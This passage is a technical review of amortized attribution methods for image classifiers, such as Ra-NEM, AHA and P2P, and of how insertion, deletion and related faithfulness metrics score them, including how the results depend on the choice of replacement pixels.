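The bound also doesn't match how the training draws $k$. In the main text, the six sizes are drawn with replacement, but in the appendix, the range is divided into six equal bins and one size is drawn from each. If the curve never falls, the second scheme has a better guarantee, because each draw differs from the average of its bin by at most the rise within that bin. The error of $\hat{Q}$ is then at most about $R/6$, or 0.17 for a full rise from 0 to 1.

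Errors on single pictures also tend to average out over a training run. Training with one size per picture gave an insertion score minus deletion score of 0.520 on ResNet50 after 252 seconds. Six sizes gave 0.607 after 700 seconds, and eight gave 0.617 after 967 seconds.

### Ra-NEM's results by classifier

Møller and colleagues trained each explainer on 10,000 unlabelled ImageNet images and tested it on 1,000 others. The table gives the insertion score minus the deletion score, with blur as the replacement for insertion and black for deletion. NEMt is an earlier network from the same framework that predicts a single mask. In this comparison, it had the same architecture as Ra-NEM.

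| Classifier | Ra-NEM | NEMt | RISE | Grad-CAM++ | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.607 | 0.505 | 0.568 | 0.484 | 0.397 |
| ConvNeXt Small | 0.468 | 0.440 | 0.253 | 0.321 | 0.332 |
| VGG16 | 0.395 | 0.304 | 0.532 | 0.502 | 0.313 |
| Vision transformer | 0.506 | 0.443 | 0.336 | 0.254 | 0.456 |

Ra-NEM beats NEMt on all four classifiers, which suggests that training on many sizes helps. The size of the gain on ConvNeXt is unclear because it is 0.095 in the paper's text but 0.028 in its detailed results.

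Ra-NEM's results against the other methods are less decisive than the paper's averages suggest. Its leads over RISE on ResNet50 and over Integrated Gradients on the transformer were not significant at the paper's threshold (*p* < 0.001). Five further training runs on ResNet50 scored between 0.581 and 0.602, all below the 0.607 in the main results. Ra-NEM came only fifth on VGG16, where extremal perturbations, searched for at a single area of 10%, scored 0.474.

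Møller and colleagues suggest that smooth maps like those of RISE suit older convolutional networks, and that Ra-NEM loses accuracy because it predicts a map without checking it against the classifier's output. The choice of replacement during training made little difference. On ConvNeXt, explainers trained with only blur, noise or black scored 0.450, 0.465 and 0.464 respectively, compared with 0.468 when trained with all three.

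### AHA: regions that share a place in the order

Schinagl and colleagues propose a ranking network called Amortized Hybrid Attribution (AHA). It scores approximate masks, whose gradient it can calculate exactly, whereas Ra-NEM scores exact masks and approximates their gradient.

Suppose a picture has $K$ regions. AHA compares each region's value $a_i$ with $K$ evenly spaced targets, $p_j = 1, \frac{K-1}{K}, \dots, \frac{1}{K}$, one for each place in the order:

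$$\tilde{L}_{ij} = \frac{-(a_i - p_j)^2 + g_{ij}}{\tau}$$

Here $g_{ij}$ is Gumbel noise and the temperature $\tau$ controls how blurred the order is. The software takes the exponential of every entry, then runs 30 iterations of Sinkhorn's algorithm, each of which divides every row by its sum and then every column by its sum. Each row and column then adds up to approximately 1, and entry $(i, j)$ is the share of place $j$ that region $i$ holds. A region's mask value at size $k$ is the sum of its shares of the first $k$ places.

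With two regions, the targets are 1 and 0.5. If the regions have values of 0.9 and 0.4, the temperature is 1 and there is no noise, the first region gets 0.56 of first place and the second gets 0.44. A mask meant to keep one region therefore shows both, each about half hidden. Widening the gap between the values from 0.5 to 10 raises the first region's share of first place to 0.99. Lowering the temperature enough has the same effect. Schinagl and colleagues argue that the loss itself favours wide gaps, because a half-hidden picture can't produce a steep rise or fall in the score.

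Sorting the pixels of a 224 by 224 picture this way would require a table with about 2.5 billion entries. AHA therefore averages the map over the cells of a grid and sorts the cells, but keeps the map at full resolution. The grid has between 7 and 28 cells per side and shifts at random from step to step, so the explainer can't adapt to fixed cell borders. On a vision transformer, random grids scored 0.715 for insertion minus deletion, fixed 28 by 28 grids 0.710 and fixed 7 by 7 grids 0.671, so most of the gain over the 7 by 7 grid comes from using finer cells.

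For each picture, AHA's loss uses 16 sizes for the set of top cells. At each size, it adds the classifier's score with those cells hidden and subtracts the score with only those cells visible, so AHA trains for both necessity and sufficiency. A small penalty discourages isolated peaks in the map.

Most of the published results are for vision transformers. The next table gives results for ViT-B/16 on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, averaged over black, grey and blurred replacements. TIS scores the transformer's output on many subsets of patches.

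| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| AHA | 0.611 | 0.138 | 0.016 |
| AHA with three refinement steps | 0.649 | 0.122 | 0.55 |
| Metric-Driven Attributions | 0.611 | 0.156 | 13.6 |
| TIS | 0.638 | 0.142 | 1.17 |

AHA matches the insertion score of Metric-Driven Attributions, which runs a separate search for each picture, and improves on its deletion score, while taking about 1/850 of the time. AHA can be refined by training the explainer for a few more steps on only the picture being explained, which amounts to a short search from a good starting point. Without this refinement, its insertion score is worse than that of TIS.

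Training AHA took about 4.5 hours on four graphics cards. Schinagl and colleagues calculate that AHA's total time, including training, falls below that of Metric-Driven Attributions after about 1,190 images and below that of TIS after about 14,000. These figures use elapsed training time. Counting the time on all four cards raises the first figure to about 4,750.

The supplement also reports results for a convolutional classifier, ConvNeXt Small. AHA had a better deletion score than Grad-CAM, 0.174 against 0.275, and refinement lowered it further to 0.158. But Grad-CAM had the better insertion score, 0.627 against 0.591 for AHA and 0.608 for the refined version. So AHA was better at finding regions whose removal lowers the classifier's score, while Grad-CAM's coarse maps were better at finding regions that are enough to produce a high score on their own. The test compared AHA only with class-activation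 methods, so it doesn't show how AHA compares with RISE or a mask search on convolutional networks.

### The two ranking networks side by side

Neither paper tests the other's network, but the detailed results allow a rough comparison. The supplement on AHA lists scores for each replacement separately, so one can subtract AHA's deletion score with black from its insertion score with blur, as in the tests of Ra-NEM. One can check whether the two test procedures agree by comparing the scores of methods that appear in both papers.

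| Classifier | Method in both papers | Ra-NEM | AHA | AHA, three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt Small | Grad-CAM++: 0.321 and 0.322 | 0.468 | 0.479 | 0.510 |
| Vision transformer | Integrated Gradients: 0.456 and 0.458 | 0.506 | 0.547 | 0.602 |

The shared methods score almost the same in both papers, so the other columns are probably comparable. However, the test images differ, and Møller and colleagues don't state the size of their transformer. Without refinement, AHA and Ra-NEM score about the same on ConvNeXt. AHA does better on the transformer, but it was trained on the full ImageNet training set of more than a million images and uses a large pretrained network to process them. Ra-NEM needed 10,000 images and about 15 minutes on one GPU.

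### When the explainer is wrong about the classifier

Most classifiers depend on the objects they name, so an explainer can greatly lower its loss by learning where objects of each class usually are, without learning what is particular to this classifier. AHA is especially prone to this because it doesn't use the classifier's activations. It computes its map from the features of DINOv3, a general-purpose vision network, and from a learned code for the requested class. Without refinement, its map stays the same even if the classifier changes after training.

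Swapping explainers between classifiers tests how much of what an explainer learns is specific to its classifier. On ViT-B/16, AHA scored 0.715 (insertion minus deletion) with its own explainer and 0.650 with the one trained for ViT-B/32. On ViT-B/32, the score fell from 0.723 to 0.683 when the explainers were swapped. Both scores stayed above 90% of their original values. Schinagl and colleagues present this as a strength, since related classifiers probably use similar evidence. But an explainer that had mostly learned where objects are would also produce this result.

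A better test uses a classifier whose evidence is known and unusual. Schinagl and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/16 on pictures in which every pair of sunglasses came with a small white circle, and its accuracy on such pictures rose to 100%. The AHA explainer for the original classifier marked the usual features of the class and missed the circle. The map moved to the circle within five refinement steps with the fine-tuned classifier. Refinement can therefore correct an outdated explainer, at least in the examples shown. To test whether training, rather than refinement, picks up such evidence, one would train an explainer for each classifier and compare their maps on the same pictures.

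Randomising the classifier's weights, a common check on attribution methods, is less informative here. Ra-NEM's maps changed almost completely under this check, and Møller and colleagues conclude that Ra-NEM had not simply learned to outline objects. But Ra-NEM takes the classifier's feature maps as input, so the maps from a network that only outlined objects would also change once randomisation made those features meaningless. AHA's unrefined maps wouldn't change at all. The check becomes informative for both methods if the researcher retrains the explainer on the randomised classifier.

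The need to retrain is a source of error, because an explainer can keep producing plausible maps after the classifier changes. Comparing the old explainer with a newly trained one on a few hundred pictures, with both scored on the new classifier, would reveal the loss in quality. Retraining may also fail. Stalder and colleagues found their Explainer harder to train for ResNet-50 than for VGG-16 on the COCO photographs, although the two classifiers were about equally accurate.

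The attribution for a single picture can be badly wrong even when the average result is good. Møller and colleagues looked for the pictures on which Ra-NEM did worst compared with other methods. On ResNet50 it had marked the wrong object, and on VGG16 it had swapped foreground and background. These were ordinary ImageNet pictures, and errors are likely to be more common on pictures unlike the training set, such as photographs from a different camera or hospital. The published tests of Ra-NEM and AHA measure accuracy only on ImageNet, apart from the added circles.

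Researchers can catch many of these errors by testing each predicted map with the classifier. If revealing the top 20% of the pixels leaves the target score near zero, they can refine the map or run a search on that picture. For a new source of pictures, it also makes sense to run a slower method such as RISE on a random sample and look at the cases where it does much better. High curve scores can't replace these checks, because both networks, like Metric-Driven Attributions, optimise nearly the same quantity that those scores measure.

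### Classifiers that come with their own mask

Some researchers train the mask network and the classifier together, so that the classifier predicts from the masked image. The mask then describes the resulting classifier, so this approach can't explain a classifier that is already in use.

*Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (Formby, Wang and Smith, 2026) trains a network to predict a mask. Noise with the same average and spread as the picture replaces the hidden part, and a ResNet-18 classifies both the masked and the whole picture. The loss adds five terms with equal weight: the classification errors on the two versions, a penalty for roughness, the difference between the internal features of the two versions, and the distance between the mask's values and a target distribution. That distribution has most of its values near 0 or 1 and an average of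 0.29. The finished masks averaged about 0.5, so they kept far more of the picture than the target would have.

On ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-18 classified 70.2% of pictures correctly, while the new model reached 69.8% on whole pictures and 68.0% on masked ones. On the small pictures of CIFAR-100, masking lowered accuracy from 75.5% to 67.0%. The masks helped when Formby and colleagues moved objects to unusual backgrounds. The new model classified 60.0% of these pictures correctly, compared with 57.2% for the ordinary network.

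The masked prediction depends only on the masked picture, so Formby and colleagues describe the visible region as sufficient by construction. However, the hidden regions are not completely hidden, because mask values between 0 and 1 leave some of the original picture visible under the noise. The guarantee also covers only the masked prediction. For the prediction on the whole picture, the team had to test the masks like any other attribution, using 500 pictures. The masks scored 0.575 on insertion and 0.160 on deletion, compared with 0.572 and 0.187 for sliding occlusion.

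The model also produces its mask before it predicts a class, so the mask can't separate the evidence for "dog" from the evidence for "tennis ball". In ultrasound scans, hiding the black background was enough to meet the target for hidden area, and the mask often kept the whole central part of the scan.

In *From Pixels to Perception*, Vandenhirtz and Vogt (2025) object to masks with intermediate values, arguing that dimming a pixel may hide it from a person but hardly affects a classifier. They also show that an evenly spaced pattern can hide 80% of the pixels with little effect on accuracy, although it explains nothing. Their model, P2P, therefore keeps or hides whole superpixels. It predicts a probability for each one and draws a mask of zeros and ones. It can also learn that certain superpixels belong together and draw them as a group, which would help with a pair like B and C in the four-region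 example.

P2P also varies the preserved area. During training, it sets a random area limit between 5% and 100% for each picture, and the loss penalises the mask only when its expected area exceeds that limit. For a new picture, P2P starts with a low limit and raises it until some class reaches a chosen probability. Vandenhirtz and Vogt don't fix the class in advance, because the final prediction would then depend on more than the visible superpixels.

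When the mask and the classifier are trained together, the mask can come to encode the class, a risk that a frozen classifier largely avoids. If the selector always kept a patch in the left corner for cats and one in the right corner for dogs, the classifier could learn to respond to the patch's position instead of its contents. Vandenhirtz and Vogt mention an earlier method, REAL-X, that guards against this by training the classifier on random masks. A similar test for a finished model is to apply the mask from one picture to another picture of a different class. If the model then predicts the first picture's class, the mask's shape is revealing the class.

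P2P's masks don't necessarily form a ranking either. The selector takes the limit as an input, so its probabilities can change with the limit, and a superpixel that P2P keeps at 10% may be dropped at 20%.

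## Scoring a ranking with insertion and deletion curves

Researchers can test a ranking by revealing or hiding regions in ranked order and running the classifier at each step. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko proposed the two standard tests of this kind in *RISE* (2018), alongside their method of averaging random masks. They objected to comparing maps with human judgements, because this can't show whether a map matches the network's decision process.

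### The procedure

The deletion algorithm that Petsiuk, Das and Saenko give in *Supplementary material for "RISE"* works as follows:

1. Record the target score for the whole picture.
2. Take the next *N* pixels in order of their values in the attribution map, highest first, and set them to zero.
3. Run the classifier and record the target score again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing of the original picture is left.
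5. Plot the scores against the fraction of steps completed and take the area under the curve (AUC).

The insertion test starts from a fully replaced, usually blurred, picture and restores the pixels in the same order. A good ranking makes the score fall quickly in the deletion test, giving a small area under the curve, and rise quickly in the insertion test, giving a large one. *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment* (Walker, Simon and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual step as the number of pixels in one row of the picture, so a 224 by 224 picture takes 224 steps.

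With equal steps, both areas are close to plain averages. If $P_t$ contains the top $t$ regions and $U$ all $n$ of them,

$$\mathrm{Ins} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} f_{P_t}, \qquad \mathrm{Del} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} f_{U \setminus P_t}$$

Schinagl and colleagues use these averages, which leave out the starting picture, but the algorithm above includes it. If the area is computed with the trapezoid rule, including the starting picture lowers insertion and raises deletion by $(f_U - f_\emptyset)/2n$. This shift is 0.11 in the four-region example, but at most about 0.002 with 224 steps. It is the same for every order, so it can't change which ranking scores best.

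### Worked scores for four regions

The table shows the two averages for three orders of the regions in the four-region example. The last row gives the mean of each over all 24 orders, which is the expected score of a random ranking.

| Order | Scores as regions appear | Insertion | Scores as regions disappear | Deletion | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, C, A, D | 0.20, 0.80, 0.95, 0.90 | 0.7125 | 0.45, 0.40, 0.05, 0 | 0.2250 | 0.4875 |
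| B, A, C, D | 0.20, 0.50, 0.95, 0.90 | 0.6375 | 0.45, 0.15, 0.05, 0 | 0.1625 | 0.4750 |
| A, B, C, D | 0.40, 0.50, 0.95, 0.90 | 0.6875 | 0.75, 0.15, 0.05, 0 | 0.2375 | 0.4500 |
| Random | 0.20, 0.42, 0.66, 0.90 | 0.5448 | 0.66, 0.42, 0.20, 0 | 0.3198 | 0.2250 |

B, C, A, D is still the best order for insertion, but B, A, C, D has the best deletion score of all 24 orders. The two differ only in whether C or A comes second. Once B is visible, adding C completes the pair and raises the score by 0.60. Once B is hidden, the pair is incomplete, so hiding C lowers the score by only 0.05, while hiding A lowers it by 0.30. An order therefore scores well on insertion if it completes one sufficient set early, and on deletion if it quickly damages every set the classifier could use. If each region added a fixed amount to the score, the same order would be best for both.

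Walker and colleagues recommend also reporting insertion minus deletion, because each test alone is biased. The ranking B, C, A, D comes first on this measure, which weights the two tests equally. It leads by 0.075 on insertion and trails by 0.0625 on deletion, so giving deletion more than 1.2 times the weight of insertion would reverse the result. Different pairs of scores can also produce the same difference, as 0.80 minus 0.40 and 0.60 minus 0.20 do, so both scores should be reported with it.

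One advantage of the difference is that its expected value for a random ranking is known. It is $(f_U - f_\emptyset)/n$, which is 0.225 here and close to zero with hundreds of steps, but only if both tests use the same replacement. If insertion uses blur and deletion uses black, a random ranking can score well above zero just because blur leaves more of the picture recognisable.

Real maps show the same conflict between the tests. In *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), which introduced the HSIC method, the deletion score improved from 0.097 to 0.090 as the grid became finer, while the insertion score worsened from 0.402 to 0.340. The paper's explanation is that deletion removes the decisive evidence sooner with a sharp map, while insertion, which starts from an empty picture, adds useful secondary evidence with a spread-out map.

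The same paper argues that deletion is more trustworthy because its first steps stay close to the original photograph. That is a fair point about the first steps, but the later ones mask the image as heavily as the insertion test does. Trusting deletion more also favors HSIC, which did best on deletion in the paper's comparisons, while RISE did best on insertion. A better basis for choosing a test is the claim the map has to support. Insertion is relevant to a claim that the top regions are enough for the score, and deletion to a claim that the classifier needs them.

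### A deletion formula that repeats insertion

Møller and colleagues state that the insertion and deletion scores add up to 1 when both tests use the same replacement, which would make a separate deletion test unnecessary. But their deletion formula removes the least important regions first and records 1 minus the score at each step, so it only repeats the insertion test in reverse. For B, C, A, D, the formula gives 0.05, 0.20, 0.80 and 1, which average 0.5125.

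Even with this formula, 0.7125 and 0.5125 add up to 1.225, not 1. The extra 0.225 arises because one average includes the whole picture and the other includes the fully hidden one. It would be negligible with 50,176 pixels. The more serious problem is that the claim does not carry over to the usual deletion test. If it did, the order with the best insertion score would also have the best deletion score, and the table shows that it doesn't always.

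The slip probably affects only the theory. Integrated Gradients scored almost the same on a vision transformer in their experiments as in those of Schinagl and colleagues, whose formula hides the most important pixels first. The scores would be unlikely to agree so closely if the two teams had measured different things.

The usual deletion test produces the same partial images as inserting the regions in reverse order. For example, hiding B, C, A and D in turn leaves ACD, AD and D, the same sets that appear when the regions are revealed in the order D, A, C, B. A low deletion score therefore means that the reversed ranking has a low insertion score.

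### Settings that change the score

A score can't be reproduced, or compared with one from another paper, unless the report states how the researcher obtained it.

| Setting | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Step size | With two regions per step, A, B, C, D and B, A, C, D both have an insertion score of 0.70, because the test never shows A or B alone. |
| Replacement | The report should name the replacement for each curve. A value of zero means black for raw pixels, but the mean colour if the program has already subtracted the mean. |
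| Class | On ViT-B/16, AHA's insertion score was 0.611 for the predicted class and 0.566 for the true class. |
| Logit or probability | With logits, a few pictures with large values can dominate an average. |
| Normalisation | Dividing by the score of the whole picture turns 0.7125 into 0.79. |
| Ties | Regions with equal values need a rule that decides which comes first. |

Some normalisation also changes the shape of the curve. Walker and colleagues describe performance information curves, a family of insertion tests that prevent each curve from falling. If the program does this by carrying forward the highest score so far, it removes the drop from 0.95 to 0.90 when D appears in the four-region example, and with it the evidence that D counts against the class.

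The choice of pictures can matter more than any of these settings. Schinagl and colleagues tested AHA on all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures, and again with the procedure from Metric-Driven Attributions, which uses 5,000 pictures that the classifier recognises with high confidence. The insertion score rose from 0.611 to 0.862 for AHA and from 0.611 to 0.856 for Metric-Driven Attributions. The replacement changed too, but AHA scored only 0.666 on the full set with blur alone, so most of the rise probably came from the choice of pictures. A method that scores 0.86 in one paper is therefore not necessarily better than one that scores 0.61 in another.

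### Binary masks and ties

A mask of zeros and ones can't fill in a complete ranking. Suppose a search returns the mask BC, with B and C at 1 and A and D at 0. Four orders agree with this mask:

| Order | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| B, C, A, D | 0.7125 | 0.2250 |
| C, B, A, D | 0.7000 | 0.2375 |
| B, C, D, A | 0.6625 | 0.3125 |
| C, B, D, A | 0.6500 | 0.3250 |

The same mask can have a difference score from 0.325 to 0.4875 depending on how ties between pixels are broken, which has nothing to do with the classifier. Many programs break ties by position in the image, revealing the tied pixels row by row. Averaging over random tie-breaks gives 0.681 for insertion and 0.275 for deletion. This removes the influence of position, but still scores the mask on an order that the search did not produce.

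The most direct test of a mask is to score it only at its own size. The score is 0.80 when only BC is shown and 0.40 when BC is hidden. The insertion and deletion averages are better suited to methods meant to rank every region.

In their own comparison, Møller and colleagues warn that comparing extremal perturbations and NEMt with ranking methods may introduce bias, because these two methods find a set of important features without ranking each one. If an extremal mask preserves 10% of the picture, about 90% of the insertion curve depends on the order of pixels that the search only marked as hidden. Ra-NEM therefore scores better than these methods partly because they weren't designed to produce rankings.

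Ties also affect maps that aren't binary. Grad-CAM sets all negative values to zero, so large parts of its map can be tied. A researcher can check for this by counting the distinct values in a map before scoring it.

### Other ways to score removal

Several variants use the same idea but record a different quantity. According to Sarpong and Commey, Tomsett and colleagues found that popular faithfulness measures correlate only weakly with one another, and that the method ranked highest by one measure often ranks lowest by another. It therefore helps to know what each variant adds.

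**Least-important-first removal** hides the lowest-ranked regions first, so a good ranking keeps the score high for as long as possible. It adds no information if it uses the same replacement as insertion, because the classifier then receives the same images, but a different replacement tests whether the insertion result still holds.

**Accuracy curves** record whether the classifier still gives the right label rather than its score. Suppose the classifier in the four-region example gives the right label whenever the target score is at least 0.6. As the regions appear, it does so at three of the four steps for the order B, C, A, D, and at two for both B, A, C, D and A, B, C, D. The last two orders therefore tie, although their average scores differ by 0.05. Losing this detail is acceptable if the reader cares only about the classifier's decision.

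Schinagl and colleagues report accuracy curves for removing the most important pixels first and for removing the least important first. On ConvNeXt, the area under the curve for most-important-first removal was 0.241 for AHA and 0.391 for Grad-CAM, where lower is better. Grad-CAM did better when the least important pixels were removed first, with 0.831 against 0.762, where higher is better. The ordinary scores show the same pattern, with AHA ahead on deletion and Grad-CAM ahead on insertion.

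**Average drop** uses the map as a mask. The researcher rescales the map from 0 to 1, multiplies the picture by it, and records the percentage by which the target score falls. A companion measure counts the pictures whose score rises. It is abbreviated PIC, as are performance information curves. The map's values set how much of each pixel stays visible, so squaring them can change the average drop a great deal even though the ranking stays the same.

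That can reverse a comparison. On ViT-B/16, Metric-Driven Attributions had a better insertion-minus-deletion score than Integrated Gradients, 0.456 against 0.369, but a much worse average drop, 49% against 23%. A map with the value 1 everywhere leaves the picture untouched and gets a perfect average drop, so this measure needs a second one, such as the average value of the map, to show how much of the picture stayed visible.

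**The minimal deletion set** is the share of the picture that must be deleted, starting with the most important regions, before the classifier changes its label. With the same threshold of 0.6, the label changes after one region is deleted for the rankings B, C, A, D and B, A, C, D, but after two for A, B, C, D. This measure is easy to explain, but it uses only one point on the deletion curve. It also depends on the ranking being tested, so a smaller set that changes the label may exist.

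### Testing the size of the values

Insertion and deletion use only the order of the values in a map. Adding the same amount to every pixel changes neither score, even though the map might then appear to say that the whole picture matters. Walker and colleagues designed Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS) to detect such changes. It compares the classifier's response with the share of the map's total value that the revealed regions hold:

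$$D_k = \frac{\sum_{i \le k} |a_i|}{\sum_{i} |a_i|}, \qquad \mathrm{MAS}_{\text{ins}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_k R_k - \frac{1}{n}\sum_k |R_k - D_k|$$

Here $a_i$ is the value of the $i$th region in the ranking, and $R_k$ is the classifier's score after $k$ steps, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 without falling. The second average is a penalty for every difference between the two curves. The deletion version adds the penalty instead of subtracting it, because lower deletion scores are better. (The full method also clips and rescales the result to stay between 0 and 1.)

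Suppose the rescaled score reaches 0.6, 0.9 and 1 as three regions appear. If a map gives these regions the values 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, its running shares match the rescaled scores exactly, so it has no penalty and scores 0.833. Adding 0.5 to each value gives 1.1, 0.8 and 0.6, and the running shares become 0.44, 0.76 and 1. The penalty is then 0.10 and the map's score falls to 0.733, although the order of the regions is the same.

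The noise penalty can change which method scores higher. On a photograph of a warplane, left integrated gradients, which averages gradients over only the early part of the usual path, had a higher insertion score than guided backpropagation (0.992 against 0.975). But its map was much noisier, with a penalty of 0.183 against 0.067, so its final score was lower (0.809 against 0.908).

Walker and colleagues also tested whether each measure puts methods in the same order from picture to picture. They scored three methods on 5,000 ImageNet pictures with ResNet-101 and calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.479 for ordinary insertion, 0.378 for ordinary deletion, and 0.657 for insertion minus deletion. It was 0.715 for the MAS version of that difference, so much of the gain over a single curve comes from the subtraction rather than the penalty.

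Consistency doesn't show that the order is right, either. In this test MAS consistently ranked guided backpropagation first, but Sarpong and Commey collect evidence that this method's maps change too little when the network's weights are randomised. A measure can be consistent simply because it rewards clean, sharp maps.

MAS also assumes that importance adds up region by region. The regions appear in descending order of value, so each one adds no more to the share $D_k$ than the one before. If a later region raises the classifier's score by more than an earlier one, no values can match the curve. In the order B, C, A, D, for example, B adds 0.20 and C then adds 0.60. Giving C the higher value doesn't help, because C then comes first and adds 0.15, and B adds 0.65. All 24 orders have this problem, so MAS penalizes every map of the example for an interaction inside the classifier.

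Møller and colleagues state that only the order of Ra-NEM's values is meaningful, and they avoid measures that assume a linear relation between the values and the change in score. A poor MAS result for Ra-NEM would therefore not be evidence that its ranking is poor.

### Methods that optimise the curves

High scores on these curves are weak evidence for a method that optimises them. They are still some evidence for AHA and Ra-NEM, which, unlike Metric-Driven Attributions, have to predict good rankings for pictures they haven't trained on. Poor results, such as Ra-NEM's fifth place on VGG16, are also informative. But high scores can't show that the curves measure the right thing.

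Schinagl and colleagues offer three additional tests to show that AHA's results aren't an artefact of its training objective. The first two use ViT-B/16 and the third ViT-B/32, all without refinement:

- On MAS, AHA's difference score was 0.471, close behind Metric-Driven Attributions at 0.497 and far ahead of TIS at 0.230.
- On ROAD, which repeats the ranked removal with a different replacement, AHA came first of four methods.
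- On a set of pictures with hand-marked objects, AHA's thresholded maps had an overlap score (intersection over union) of 0.667, compared with 0.702 for Metric-Driven Attributions and 0.586 for TIS.

MAS and ROAD are not fully independent of AHA's training loss. MAS contains the insertion and deletion curves that AHA was trained on, and ROAD removes pixels in the same ranked order. Object overlap is independent of that loss, but it measures agreement with people, and AHA's general-purpose vision features could help it score well on this test regardless of what the classifier uses.

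For convolutional networks, AHA's most useful extra result is its average drop on ConvNeXt, 24% compared with 42% for Grad-CAM. AHA's loss doesn't include average drop, but both depend on the classifier's score for masked pictures. There is no figure for how much of the picture each map left visible, so part of AHA's advantage could come from its maps being brighter overall.

Ra-NEM's best additional evidence is the minimal deletion set. Møller and colleagues replaced pixels with zeros until the label changed, and report the share of the picture this took:

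| Classifier | Ra-NEM | RISE | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 16.8% | 24.2% | 31.3% |
| ConvNeXt Small | 21.2% | 43.8% | 53.2% |

Ra-NEM's loss rewards only regions that keep the score high when shown alone, so this test measures something Ra-NEM wasn't directly trained for. But the test uses one of the replacements from training, and it leaves out VGG16, the classifier on which Ra-NEM did badly on the insertion and deletion curves.

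Møller and colleagues also measured how much each map changed when they added slight noise to the picture. Ra-NEM's maps were the most stable on average over the four classifiers, but not on ConvNeXt, where Ra-NEM scored 0.168 (lower is better), compared with 0.107 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.079 for Information Bottleneck Attribution, which limits how much of the picture reaches the classifier. This measure is independent of the insertion curve, but a method that returned the same map for every picture would get a perfect score, so stability alone is not evidence of faithfulness.

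## Checking how far the score depends on the removal procedure

A method can come first in an insertion or deletion test because it ranks regions well, or because its maps happen to suit the way the test replaces pixels. To separate these two causes, a researcher can keep the maps fixed, change only how the test removes pixels, and check whether the methods stay in the same order.

### The same maps under eleven replacements

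Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, ran this experiment with ResNet50 on ImageNet. They made 14,000 attribution maps with a dozen or more methods and scored them with eleven replacements:

- uniform or normal noise
- a single colour (zero, a random colour, or the mean or median of the dataset)
- material from the same picture (its average colour, or its pixels shuffled locally or across the whole image)
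- the picture with either the strengths or the phases of its frequencies scrambled

Blur, the usual starting point for insertion, is not on the list.

Under deletion, the ranking of the methods changed so much between replacements that someone could favour one method just by choosing the replacement. Insertion gave a much steadier ranking on ResNet50. The ranking was less steady on a vision transformer, in a test with nine replacements and 6,000 maps.

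Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff had already found that the order of six attribution methods depends on the replacement. To reduce this dependence, they remove the least important regions first, then start again and remove the most important first. They subtract the second score from the first and call the difference symmetric relevance gain. If both directions use the same replacement, this equals insertion minus deletion, and a replacement that lowers both curves by the same amount does not change it.

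According to Picard and colleagues, subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score made the order of the methods more stable in the original tests. But when they tested 12 methods with 10 replacements, the order was as unstable as with insertion or deletion alone. They suggest that the original tests used only replacements that remove little information. The subtraction is therefore not enough to make a comparison independent of the replacement.

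### Why even a linear score gives different winners

The same problem arises with a score that is just a weighted sum of pixel values. Replacing pixel $i$ lowers such a score by

$$w_i\,(x_i - r_i)$$

where $w_i$ is the weight, $x_i$ the original value and $r_i$ the replacement. The best order for deletion, and also for insertion, starts with the pixel whose replacement lowers the score most. Here is an invented case with two pixels:

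| Pixel | Weight | Value | Fall in score with black (0) | Fall in score with grey (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Q | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 | −0.3 |

The correct order depends on the replacement colour. Q should come first when regions are replaced with black, but P should come first when they are replaced with grey, because turning Q grey raises the score.

Picard and colleagues prove that Integrated Gradients, sliding occlusion, RISE, and the gradient multiplied by the pixel value all give the best order for a linear score when removed pixels are replaced with zero. All four methods compare the picture with black in some way, so a test that uses black favors them.

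They also claim that the plain gradient gives the best deletion order when the test adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each pixel, but the proof has a sign error. The noise adds 0.5 on average, which raises the score by 0.5 for P and 1.5 for Q, so starting with the largest weight gives the highest deletion curve instead of the lowest. The general conclusion still holds, as the black and grey columns show.

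### Removing information while keeping the picture familiar

Picard and colleagues want a replacement to remove the evidence while keeping the picture similar to those the network was trained on. They measure removal by how far the overall size of the logits falls as the replacement covers more of the picture. They measure similarity by the distance between the picture's internal features and those of the nearest training picture. Among the existing replacements, those that removed more information also made the pictures less similar to the training pictures. With most of them, ResNet50 often still predicted some class with confidence even when the replacement filled the whole picture.

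Because of this trade-off, the team distrusts the steadier results for insertion. They report that 80% of the insertion score comes from unfamiliar pictures, while 80% of the deletion score comes from fairly familiar ones. They think insertion rewards whichever method gets the network back to a recognisable picture fastest, regardless of the replacement.

That explanation is plausible, but the figures don't establish it, because methods may not differ at the steps that contribute most to a score. In the four-region example, the last insertion step adds a score of 0.90 to every order, so it has no effect on the comparison. A better test would measure the gaps between methods separately for familiar and unfamiliar pictures.

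Filling hidden pixels with a generative model keeps pictures familiar to the classifier, but it can restore the hidden evidence. In one example, Picard and colleagues hid two sets of pixels, one random and one structured. The generator rebuilt nearly the same picture in both cases, so the deletion test could not distinguish the two rankings.

Their own proposal is to make the replacement from the classifier itself. They fix the strength $r$ of each frequency at its average for the dataset and search for the phases $\varphi$ that make the network's features as small as possible:

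$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi}\, \big\|f_\ell\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\big)\big\|^2$$

Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the frequencies into an image, and $f_\ell$ gives the features that enter the network's last layer. If these features are all zero, the logits depend only on that layer's fixed biases, so the image provides no evidence for any class. The resulting images differed greatly among nine networks, so each classifier needs its own image.

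Picard and colleagues report that this replacement balances removal and familiarity better than the others. However, the search almost guarantees good results on both measures, because small features produce small logits and limit the distance to the nearest training picture. The search also optimises the image as a whole, whereas insertion and deletion paste parts of it into a photograph, where the new edges could activate features again. The new image is not among the eleven replacements used for the rankings, so the paper doesn't show that it ranks methods more reliably.

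### Retraining the classifier on altered pictures

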